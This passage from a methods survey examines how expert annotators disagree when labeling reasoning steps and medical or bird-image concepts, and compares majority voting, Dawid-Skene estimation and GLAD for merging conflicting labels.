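Even annotators who agree on the first error need a rule for the steps that follow it. For example, a hall has 12 rows of 15 seats, and 160 people hold tickets. The task is to say whether everyone gets a seat and how many seats stay empty. A model might write the following solution.

1. The hall has 12 × 15 = 170 seats.
2. So everyone gets a seat.
3. So 10 seats stay empty.
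4. Checking step 1, 12 × 15 is 180.
5. So 20 seats stay empty.

Only step 1 contains a miscalculation. Step 2 uses the wrong number but reaches a true conclusion, while step 3 subtracts correctly but reaches a false one. Steps 4 and 5 correct the error. Five possible rules for labeling these steps would each produce a different set of labels.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
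|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | wrong | none | none | none | none |
| Reject steps that build on an error or contradict an earlier step | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Reject steps that build on an error until the solution corrects it | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
| Judge each step by whether its own claims are true | wrong | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
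| Accept valid reasoning from a wrong number | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |

ProcessBench, LSR-Ben and the main phase of PRM800K stop labeling at the first error. This rule takes the least work and leaves the least room for disagreement, but it doesn't record whether a later step corrects the error, so the solution above is labeled only "wrong" even though it ends with the right answers.

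AgentProcessBench rejects dependent steps until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated task, and it counts the correction as a good step. Zhao and colleagues' rule gives the same labels here because it rejects any later step that uses an earlier error as a premise. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses the fourth rule. It judges each step by that step's own factual claims, so repeating a false claim counts as a new error, but an earlier step's label does not affect later steps.

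Teachers often use the last rule, which they call "error carried forward", when they mark exams. Pandit and colleagues forbid it. In their example, a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and annotators must mark both steps wrong.

However, their instructions treat repairs inconsistently. The instructions for human annotators require a conclusion to follow from earlier correct steps or from the question, as steps 4 and 5 do. The prompt for the models under test requires each step to be consistent with all previous steps, and step 4 contradicts step 1. A model that followed this prompt literally would label steps 4 and 5 wrong and lose points for disagreeing with the human labels. The effect may be small, because models asked for a finished proof are unlikely to leave their corrections in it.

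Depending on the labeling rule, the share of labeled steps marked wrong in this solution ranges from 20% to 100%. Error rates from datasets with different rules therefore can't be compared, and merging such datasets would create conflicting labels even if every annotator had found the same mistake.

### Missed errors and disputes over rigour

Two experts may disagree because one overlooked something. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs by language models. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs received grades from two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from an error that one judge had missed. Clearer instructions could not have prevented these disagreements,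 but pointing out the error usually could have.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate each judge's error rate $p$ from the agreement rate. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives a $p$ of about 5%. The calculation assumes that every proof has one correct verdict and that judges make mistakes independently. If some of the disagreements were legitimate differences of opinion, 5% overstates carelessness. If judges tend to miss the same subtle errors, it understates it.

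In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied grading in a university course. Three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants divided up 30 answers to a five-part proof problem so that one graduate and one undergraduate graded each answer. The two graders agreed on 86.67% of the grades for solution quality. When they disagreed, it was again often because one of them had missed a mistake.

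The assistants disagreed with a language model for other reasons. The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did, and it penalised students for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports a similar pattern for university-level proofs. Human experts often accepted unstated steps in contour integration, a standard technique in complex analysis, while models rejected valid solutions that left them out.

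These disputes are about rigour, since both sides see the same gap but disagree about whether the solution has to close it. In the earlier fraction example, the marker objected to multiplying by $3x - 7$ without ruling out that it was zero. This evidence compares people with models, so it does not show how often human experts have such disputes with each other.

When experts disagree about how rigorous a proof must be, a benchmark's instructions can settle the question, but benchmarks set different standards. Dekoninck and colleagues told judges which omissions a correct proof may contain. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to record every error, however minor, and to reject claims without enough support. Members of each group could agree closely with one another while the two groups gave the same proof opposite labels.

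The position of an error can be a matter of convention too. If a proof omits a case, no line contains the mistake. Pandit and colleagues tell annotators to mark the last step as wrong if the gap is in the main argument, or the step that states the intermediate result if the gap is in the argument for that result. Without such a rule, one expert might choose the conclusion and another the step where the proof first splits into cases.

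Step size also affects the position. Some models break a line of algebra into several fragments, while others put a whole argument into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both had a language model redraw the breaks so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning. Smaller steps give experts more places to disagree about, even if they object to the same calculation.

These causes cannot be separated using ProcessBench's votes, because its annotators did not have to record what kind of error they had found. They are easier to separate in LSR-Ben, where annotators exchanged reasons. An annotator who has overlooked a mistake will usually concede when a colleague points it out, so splits that remain after two rounds are more likely to be real disputes. Roughly a fifth of the retained solutions still had a two-to-one split, although some of the dissenting annotators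 may have lacked the knowledge to follow the objection. Comparing the votes before and after the discussions would show how much of the initial disagreement came from overlooked mistakes.

### Valid steps that may not help

A step can be true and still contribute nothing, and experts find it harder to judge whether a step contributes than whether it is correct. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 68.9% of the time on whether a solution showed mathematical insight and 66.7% on whether it contained incorrect logic. The usual graders know each question's subject better, so they might agree more often.

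Lightman and colleagues describe PRM800K's third label, "neutral", in two ways. In the main text, it marks ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In their summary of the labeling instructions, it marks steps that are correct, reasonable and easy to check but make no progress, and any step that falls short of this is negative. A subtly misleading step could therefore be neutral under the first description and negative under the second.

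Lightman and colleagues valued the neutral label because it let them wait until they scored solutions to decide whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative. Counting them as positive worked best.

AgentProcessBench's neutral label covers steps where a web page fails to load through no fault of the agent, restatements that add nothing, and actions whose effect is unclear. The label doesn't distinguish between annotators who were sure a step was useless and those who were unsure whether it was useful. Neutral steps made up 2.6% to 10.2% of the total, depending on the task and whether the agent succeeded.

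Without a neutral label, annotators have to treat a harmless restatement as either good or bad. ProcessBench's annotators would have no error to mark. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses a rubric for systems that answer questions by searching documents. That rubric labels the same restatement bad, because a step counts as good only if it makes a verifiable contribution.

PRO-Step's audit measured agreement between two language models, QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7, not between human experts. The models agreed very little on reasoning steps, with a kappa of 0.12, compared with 0.52 for searches and 0.82 for final answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the low value to the subjectivity of deciding whether a passage of reasoning provides new, useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 is imprecise.

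In a separate check, members of the research team labeled 50 of the system's attempts and agreed with QwQ-32B's labels on 84% of the steps. That figure covers all kinds of steps. Only 0.5% of the steps that QwQ-32B labeled for training were pure reasoning, so in a similar sample, people could agree with the model on 84% of the steps and still disagree with it about nearly every reasoning step.

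## How often experts agree on named concepts

Annotators make smaller judgements for concept models than for process reward models. A dermatologist can check a mole for white streaks without following an argument from the start. Even so, within a single set of images, agreement can be moderate for one feature and close to chance for another.

The labels used to train concept models often hide this variation. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) uses the knee X-rays, the CUB bird photographs and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Each of its CheXpert labels comes from one radiologist's report, so the labels cannot show whether a second radiologist would agree. The paper describes a fracture as a finding that a non-expert can easily recognise, and an enlarged heart as one that needs a nurse or physician, but radiologists disagree about both.

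### Chest X-rays, finding by finding

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes a study in which three board-certified radiologists in each arm read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. Krippendorff's alpha between individual readers was highest for fractures and enlarged hearts, at 0.51 for both. Most disagreements about fractures arose because a reader missed one, often a subtle one. With enlarged hearts, the readers differed over how large a heart has to be to count as enlarged.

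*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for a dataset called REVEAL-CXR. A language model extracted a list of findings from the original report on each of 1,000 X-rays. Three radiologists from a group of 17 specialists then looked at each X-ray and accepted the list or objected to it, and their notes were used to correct it. Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist's list with the majority's.

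| Finding | Alpha between independent readers | Main source of their disagreement | Kappa against the majority, REVEAL-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | Missed fractures | not included |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | Threshold | 0.76 |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.44 | Classification of the abnormality | 0.48 |
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 0.37 | Ambiguous cases | 0.75 |
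| Edema (excess fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | Threshold | not included |
| Nodule | 0.18 | Misses, threshold and classification | 0.71 |

The REVEAL-CXR figures overstate how well two radiologists would agree without a suggested list. A radiologist who accepted the list also accepted that every other finding was absent, so two radiologists who both overlooked a nodule missing from the list would count as agreeing about it. Still, in 619 of the 1,000 cases most of the radiologists objected to something on the list, so they did not simply accept the suggestions.

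Each radiologist's own vote also counted toward the majority. If three people label X-rays by tossing coins, each matches the majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.50. This baseline depends on how common the finding is. The majority marked airspace opacity in 85% of X-rays, and the radiologists' kappa of 0.48 is barely higher than the 0.43 or so that three people guessing at random would reach at that rate, assuming that all three lists entered every vote.

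Part of the dispute over airspace opacity may be about its definition. Wei and colleagues define it as fluid, pus, blood or cells filling the lung's air sacs, but the examples they gave the language model also included atelectasis, the collapse of part of the lung. A radiologist who saw a collapsed area could accept the suggested label based on the examples or reject it based on the definition.

### Features that vary by degree

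Experts tend to disagree most about concepts that require them to set a cutoff for a property that varies by degree. They agree more often about distinct objects. In *SAGE* (Oli, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of endoscopy images from a hospital in Nepal, three medical experts independently labeled 100 images. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for the number of polyps and 0.69 for the instrument in view, but 0.62 for the type of abnormality and 0.58 for whether visibility was good, fair or absent. Only the first two exceed 0.67, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

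The lowest values were 0.53 for the section of the gut and 0.51 for anatomical landmarks, both of which are matters of fact. Oli and colleagues attribute these values to complex anatomy. The use of single still images probably contributed too, since they do not show how far the instrument has travelled, which an endoscopist normally knows.

Agreement varies most for skin features. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (2022), Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues had five dermatologists examine 200 magnified images of skin lesions, about half of them melanomas. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for some of the 22 features they compared.

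| Feature | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 |
| Asymmetric structure, yes or no | 0.49 |
| Three or more colours | 0.46 |
| Streaks or pseudopods | 0.45 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 |
| Asymmetric structure, on 0, 1 or 2 axes | 0.36 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 |
| Blue-black pigmentation | 0.18 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 |

A clinician who checks a melanoma model's report of "streaks" is checking a feature on which dermatologists reach only moderate agreement. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues suggest that basic diagnostic rules for non-experts should include only features that most dermatologists can easily identify. A developer could choose a model's concepts in the same way, but the model would lose some information. Blue-black pigmentation would be among the first concepts excluded, even though it has a clear published definition and can raise suspicion of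 certain lesions.

Experts agreed less when asked for more detail, as the two rows on asymmetry show. Part of the drop comes from using Fleiss' kappa, which counts near misses as full disagreements.

Coarser grades don't reliably help, though. Four radiologists checked each of the 1,018 chest scans in the LIDC/IDRI database for lung nodules and rated features of the larger nodules. *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* compares their ratings of 1,880 nodules on an index where 0 means identical ratings. The radiologists differed most on subtlety, or how hard a nodule is to see (0.234), and on how well defined its margin is (0.223). They differed less on spiculation, the spikes that radiate from some nodules (0.162), and on calcification (0.039).

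The margin scale runs from 1 for poorly defined to 5 for sharp. When the researchers reduced it to two grades, disagreement rose to 0.277 if they counted a 3 as poorly defined and fell to 0.169 if they counted it as sharp. Presumably the ratings of a single nodule were often split between 3 and 4, so dividing the scale there turned small differences into full disagreements.

The lowest value, 0.005 for a nodule's internal structure, is weak evidence that radiologists can judge this concept reliably. Nearly all nodules probably consist of soft tissue, so the radiologists would usually agree even by chance, and the index does not correct for that.

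These ratings also leave out disagreement about whether a nodule was there. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, only 928 (34.7%) were marked that way by all four. By then, each radiologist had seen the others' anonymous marks and had a chance to reconsider. Only the radiologists who marked a nodule rated its features, so a concept label such as "spiculated" may come from just one or two of the four.

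### The same concept in different studies

Agreement also depends on who applies a concept and what they apply it to. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, pairs of readers agreed 95% of the time on one sign of tissue pulling towards a lung nodule, 64% on the nodule's margin, and 47% on the type of a well-defined margin. *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator* reports kappas of at least 0.80 for margin and spiculation in small solid nodules. Solid nodules may have clearer edges than the hazy ones in the first study, and the three radiologists in the second may have shared more precise definitions.

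Pathologists' judgements of precancerous changes in the mouth varied in a similar way. *Independent Multicentre Validation of the ‘Six‐Point’ Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* compares agreement on six microscopic features with that in an earlier study. Complete agreement on whether the cells of the lining had lost cohesion fell from 73% to 47%. For unusually dark cell nuclei, it rose from 49% to 91%, but kappa rose only from 0.32 to 0.33, probably because nearly all the samples in the later study received the same label.

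A published kappa for a concept is therefore only a rough guide to the agreement a developer should expect on new images with new annotators. A pilot using the developer's own definitions would be more informative.

### Borderline diagnoses

The breast biopsy research, in which pathologists repeated only 53% of their own atypia diagnoses, also compared 115 pathologists with a panel of three experts. The panel members diagnosed 240 biopsies independently, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. Each of the 115 pathologists read 60 of the biopsies, with one slide per biopsy and no standard definitions. Of their 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the reference diagnosis.

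| Reference diagnosis | Participants' diagnoses that matched | Panel members' first diagnoses that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

The panel members had an advantage because their opinions shaped the reference. The overall agreement rate of 75.3% also depends on the mix of slides. The researchers deliberately made atypia 30% of the set, and a more ordinary mix would probably have raised the rate.

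Diagnoses are final answers, but pathologists face the same difficulty with an intermediate concept such as "atypical cells present", because tissue changes gradually from benign to malignant and they have to divide it into categories. Participants matched the reference diagnosis on 48% of the atypia slides, gave 35% a less serious diagnosis and gave 17% a more serious one, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the boundary with benign tissue. Atypia's position between two other categories cannot alone explain the low agreement, since ductal carcinoma in situ also has a neighbour on each side and participants matched it 84% of the time.

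Experience made a modest difference. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five.

Skin tumours show a similar pattern. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, expert pathologists reviewed 792 slides. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.74 for ordinary moles and 0.73 for invasive melanoma, but 0.43 for melanoma that had not yet become invasive. One pathologist gave that diagnosis to 4.7% of the slides and another to 18.6%. The experts failed to reach a majority on 33% of the thinnest invasive melanomas, compared with under 3.5% of thicker ones.

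Disagreement can also be more common where a mistake would do more harm. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, compared outlines that different annotators had drawn around 2,394 skin lesions. The overlap between outlines, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), averaged 0.79 for benign lesions and 0.75 for malignant ones. The difference is small, but a developer who discards the images with the least agreement would lose a disproportionate share of the cancers.

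### What a medical choice promotes

Some concepts describe the values at stake in a decision, and annotators cannot settle disagreements about them by looking more closely at an image. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. Tags on each option record whether it promotes, violates or is neutral towards each of four values: respect for the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoidance of harm, and fairness. For example, holding a psychiatric patient against their will might promote benefit and the avoidance of harm but violate the patient's wishes.

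Eight physicians tagged the cases again, two or three per case, without seeing the original tags or each other's. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59.0% of tags, and alpha was 0.53. Even these figures may slightly overstate agreement, because all eight had helped write or approve the original cases.

In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other did not. The remaining 17% were direct conflicts between "promotes" and "violates", so physicians took opposite sides on only about 7% of all tags. They mostly disagreed about whether a value was involved enough to count. The tag definitions allow this kind of disagreement. A choice is neutral if it does not "meaningfully engage" a value, while failing to pursue an available benefit violates the value of benefit. A physician who applied the second definition strictly could tag almost any decision to withhold treatment as a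 violation.

A separate panel of 25 physicians chose between the two options in each case, and their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.24. Chandak and colleagues designed the cases to divide physicians, and the two coefficients are not directly comparable. Still, physicians appear to have agreed more about how each option affects a patient's interests than about which option to recommend. An overseer could use such tags to see which interests a recommendation sacrifices, even if other physicians would have recommended the other option.

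### Bird photographs and voted labels

In CUB, the standard image dataset for concept models, a single crowd worker labeled the features in each of the 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels match Koh and colleagues' majority vote for the species on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rises to just 84% for labels that workers marked as definite, so the workers' doubts explain little of the mismatch.

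Some mismatches are the workers' mistakes, such as labelling tail colour in a photograph that shows only the head. Others arise because the vote gives all birds of a species the same label, even when a bird's pose hides the feature or when males and females differ.

A model can score perfectly on the voted labels without detecting the features themselves. Suppose workers labelled most photographs of a species "black tail". The vote then gives that label to every photograph of the species, including one in which a branch hides the tail. A model that recognises the species from its head can get every label right by outputting the species' list of features. A model that reported only what the worker saw in each photograph would score about 82%, so a near-perfect concept score on CUB is a reason to suspect that the model is inferring features from the species.

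Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the per-image feature labels alone. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, while published concept models exceed 70%. The comparison does not prove that those models ignore their concepts, because errors in the labels lower the classifiers' accuracy, and an image model can detect differences in degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

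A second experiment further supports the species explanation. Saralajew and colleagues made a network compute each concept score from a small patch of the image. Their accuracy in predicting species from those scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the per-image labels allow. Much of the extra accuracy had therefore come from the wider image.

The CUB figures are evidence of noisy labels from non-experts and of how voting across different birds changes those labels. None of them measures disagreement between bird experts, because the annotators were not ornithologists and no photograph was labeled by two people independently.

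### Agreement that hides a shared error

Dermatology probably offers an example of experts agreeing on a wrong label because they all have trouble seeing the same feature. Erythema, or reddening, is harder to see on dark skin, where it often looks violet or dusky. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a dataset that describes 3,230 photographs with 48 concepts defined by dermatologists. They removed near-duplicates and compared photographs of the same disease on light and dark skin.

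The odds that an annotator marked erythema on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. At that ratio, if annotators marked it in 60% of the light-skin photographs of a disease, they would mark it in about 20% of the dark-skin photographs. Annotators marked darkened and lightened patches more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Raised bumps and scaling, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

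A second dermatologist looking at the same photograph would probably miss the same faint redness. Double labeling could then produce high agreement on "absent" without correcting the error. Adjudication would not help, because the two readers would have no disagreement to resolve.

Li and colleagues could not confirm that the missing labels were annotators' oversights. They looked for mentions of erythema in dermatologists' captions of photographs labeled as free of it in SkinCon. If annotators had missed more cases on dark skin, erythema should appear more often in the captions for dark skin. The odds ratio was 0.93, but with only 109 photographs the 95% interval ran from 0.16 to 1.81. The caption writers also worked from the same photographs, so they may have missed the same cases. The pigment result may be partly real, because inflammation leaves dark patches more often on darker skin.

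A concept model trained on the SkinCon labels reproduced the erythema pattern on new photographs, with an odds ratio of 0.25, although it was not given the patients' skin type. Li and colleagues then tested three automatic methods that use a trained model's predictions to find wrong labels. The methods scored between 0.48 and 0.65 at ranking photographs with a possible missed erythema above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only how often annotators mark erythema for each disease scored 0.72.

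The captions may favour that baseline, since a dermatologist who suspects a disease may mention the redness that usually accompanies it. But two of the methods also have a weakness that more data of the same kind would not fix. They look for labels that differ from the model's predictions, so they will not catch faint redness that annotators missed if the model has learned the same error. Li and colleagues recommend comparing label rates across skin tones for every concept and describing in the annotation guidelines what erythema looks like on dark skin. Examining the patient in person could show whether the redness was there.

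## Reducing several judgements to one label

The losses that train concept models and process reward models take one target per item, so a developer with several conflicting labels needs a way to combine them. Voting, statistical models and discussion can all do this, but each relies on assumptions about why the annotators disagreed.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to record the label that most annotators chose. It works well if each item has one right answer, the annotators are right more often than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, so that one annotator's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. If three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

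$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a majority label that is right 90% of the time, and five produce one that is right 94% of the time. If three annotators are each right only 60% of the time, their majority label is right 65% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority label is less accurate than a single annotator's.

Voting does not improve labels when there are only two annotators. If they agree, the result is the label either would have given alone, and if they disagree, there is a tie. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 32% of items. Breaking those ties with a coin flip gives 80% accuracy, the same as using one annotator. Nearly all the HealthBench cases had two graders, so a vote could not have settled most of the physicians' disagreements.

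Voting can also waste the work of a good annotator. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the majority is right 82% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first annotator's labels alone. Xu and Jurgens likewise warn that on complex tasks the true experts may be outnumbered.

These calculations treat disagreement as error. Suppose instead that 60% of dermatologists would call a mole's border irregular and 40% would not, because they draw the line in different places. Two randomly chosen panels of three, each deciding by majority vote, would give the mole different labels 46% of the time. Larger panels would give more consistent labels, but the dataset would still record the view of 60% of dermatologists as fact.

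Majority votes on separate concepts can add up to a position that few of the voters hold. Suppose a mole counts as suspicious only if it is asymmetric and has an irregular border. One expert sees both features, another sees only the asymmetry, and a third sees only the irregular border. Two of the three experts see each feature, so voting on the features separately leads to the label "suspicious", although two of the three would say the mole is not.

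Comparisons between responses can also form loops, in which annotators collectively prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to handle these loops in a Chinese-language benchmark for reward models. Different annotators compared the five responses to each prompt, three at a time. An algorithm then merged the responses in each loop into a tie, repeating this until no loops remained. The benchmark leaves out ties and contains about 7 of the 10 possible comparisons per prompt.

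This method avoids inventing an order, but a single mistake can make it discard a lot of sound evidence. If the annotators rank five responses consistently, except that one annotator prefers the last response to the first, all five form one loop and the whole ranking is lost.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

A vote gives every annotator the same weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each annotator's error rate without knowing any of the right answers.

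Their model assumes that every item $i$ has one unobserved true label, and that a share $\pi_k$ of the items have the true label $k$. Each annotator $m$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $\theta^{(m)}_{kj}$ is the probability that the annotator says $j$ when the true label is $k$. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model also assumes that each annotator behaves the same way across all items and that annotators' errors are independent of one another given the true label.

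If we knew the tables, Bayes' rule would give the probability that item $i$ has the true label $k$, where $z_{im}$ is the label that annotator $m$ gave it:

$$p_i(k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_m \theta^{(m)}_{k,\,z_{im}}}{\sum_l \pi_l \prod_m \theta^{(m)}_{l,\,z_{im}}}$$

Suppose annotator A, who is right 95% of the time, says that a feature is present. Annotators B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, say that it is absent. If the feature is present in half of all images, the probability that it is present in this one is

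$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.152}{0.170} = 0.89$$

The model therefore outputs "present", although the vote was two to one for "absent". It would take eight annotators like B to outweigh A. The result also depends on how common the feature is. If it is present in only 10% of images, the same three labels give a probability of 0.48 that it is present, and the model outputs "absent".

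A developer can keep the 0.89 as a soft label, but it is an estimate that holds only if the model's assumptions do. The other kinds of soft label record either the share of annotators who said "present", which here is a third, or one annotator's confidence.

In practice nobody knows the tables, so Dawid and Skene estimate them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps. One step uses the current tables to calculate $p_i(k)$ for every item. The other uses those probabilities to update the tables and the share of items with each label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the updates, which in the notation used here are

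$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k), \qquad \theta^{(m)}_{kj} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

An item with a 0.89 probability of "present" counts as 0.89 of a present item and 0.11 of an absent one. Annotators who often match the current estimates get tables with lower error rates, which give them more weight in the next round. The algorithm stops when the estimates settle.

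The calculation never uses known correct answers. The labels would fit equally well if the two categories were swapped and the annotators were usually wrong, so the result depends on the assumption, built into the starting guess, that annotators are usually right.

### Three readers and 1,692 chest X-rays

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applied this model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently judged whether each X-ray showed pleural thickening, in which the lining around the lungs thickens. They all said "absent" for 1,513 men and "present" for 34, and split on the other 145. The table compares the error rates calculated by treating the majority vote as the truth with the model's estimates.

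| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, judged by the vote | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarms, estimated by the model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases, judged by the vote | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Missed cases, estimated by the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

The model's estimates for missed cases are higher because the vote treats every lone "present" as a false alarm, while the model allows that the other two readers may have missed something. With the published error rates, a lone "present" has about a 27% chance of being right if it comes from reader 1 or reader 3, and about a 6% chance if it comes from reader 2.

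None of these chances exceeds 50%, and whenever two readers said "present" the probability is about 95% or higher. The model's most probable label therefore matches the vote for every man in the study. The model adds a measure of how far to trust each label and a higher estimate of how common the condition is, 5.4% instead of 4.5%.

The rates for missed cases are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition according to the model. Reader 2's apparently worse rate could be due to chance.

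Three is also the smallest number of annotators for which this method works without outside information. For a yes-or-no question, each of the $R$ annotators has two error rates, and the share of positive items is also unknown, which makes $2R + 1$ unknowns. The annotators' labels form $2^R$ possible patterns, which provide $2^R - 1$ independent frequencies. Two annotators give five unknowns and only three frequencies. Three give seven of each, which is just enough to estimate the error rates but not to test the model's assumptions. Four give nine unknowns and 15 frequencies, which leaves some to test the assumptions with.

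*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless used the model to merge labels from only two language-model classifiers. The researchers set the initial error tables from 400 human labels and set the model to favour tables in which the classifiers are usually right. Labels from two classifiers cannot determine the tables, so the results depend on those choices.

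The number of error rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of categories. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, each reader has 20. Dawid and Skene studied five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which required 60 error rates. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples. Xu and Jurgens describe one remedy, which is to assume that annotators' error rates come from a shared distribution, so that the model treats an annotator with few labels as roughly typical.

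### Allowing for difficult items

The Dawid-Skene model ignores how difficult an item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. A radiologist has the same chance of missing an obvious fracture as a faint one. An extension called GLAD gives each item its own value. The probability that annotator $m$ labels item $i$ correctly becomes

$$P(z_{im} = y_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

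where $y_i$ is the true label, $\alpha_m$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with $\beta_i = 1.5$ but only 60% of the time on an item with $\beta_i = 0.2$. At $\beta_i = 0$, every annotator is guessing and the labels provide no information about the truth.

GLAD can therefore show a developer which labels to treat with caution. But it adds an unknown for every item, which must often be estimated from only two or three labels. It still assumes that each item has one right label. If dermatologists split over a mole because they define "irregular" differently, GLAD will treat the mole as difficult to label.

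### Annotators who share their mistakes

People who train together may learn to make the same mistakes, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose annotators A, B and C are each right 80% of the time about a feature that is present in half of the images. B and C trained together and always make the same mistakes, while A's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Under the independence assumption, two annotators can always agree only if neither makes any errors. The model therefore estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and that A, who matches them on 68% of the images, is 68% accurate. Whenever A disagrees with them, the model gives A's label zero probability, although A is right in half of those cases.

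Real annotators share only some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker. Walter and Irwig note that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways, which can make an independent colleague look less skilled. They could not rule this out in their own data, because shared errors between readers 1 and 3 would also explain reader 2's worse figures. Torrance (1994) likewise describes how the model underestimates the error rates of annotators who share mistakes and overestimates those of independent ones.

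Torrance-Rynard, in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, found that the bias from dependent errors is often fairly small but can be more serious when a condition is rare and the tests produce many false alarms. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that, with three tests, the estimates "clearly have no basis" if the errors are not independent. These findings are compatible because the bias may be small even though a developer with three annotators cannot tell from their labels whether it is.

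With four or more annotators, a developer can compare the observed frequency of each pattern of labels with the frequency the model predicts. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may miss shared errors, and that a poor fit can have causes other than shared errors.

### Two schools with different definitions

The model also goes wrong when annotators correctly apply different definitions. Suppose five radiologists label the same X-rays for an enlarged heart, each applying their own definition perfectly. Three use a broad definition and two use a strict one. The heart is enlarged by both definitions in 30% of the X-rays, only by the broad one in 20%, and by neither in 50%.

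The Dawid-Skene model fits these labels best when it treats the broad definition as the truth, and it then estimates that the strict radiologists miss 40% of enlarged hearts. If the developer had hired three strict radiologists and two broad ones, the model would have treated the strict definition as the truth and estimated a false alarm rate of 29% for the broad radiologists. The number of radiologists from each school therefore determines both which definition the model uses and which radiologists appear unreliable.

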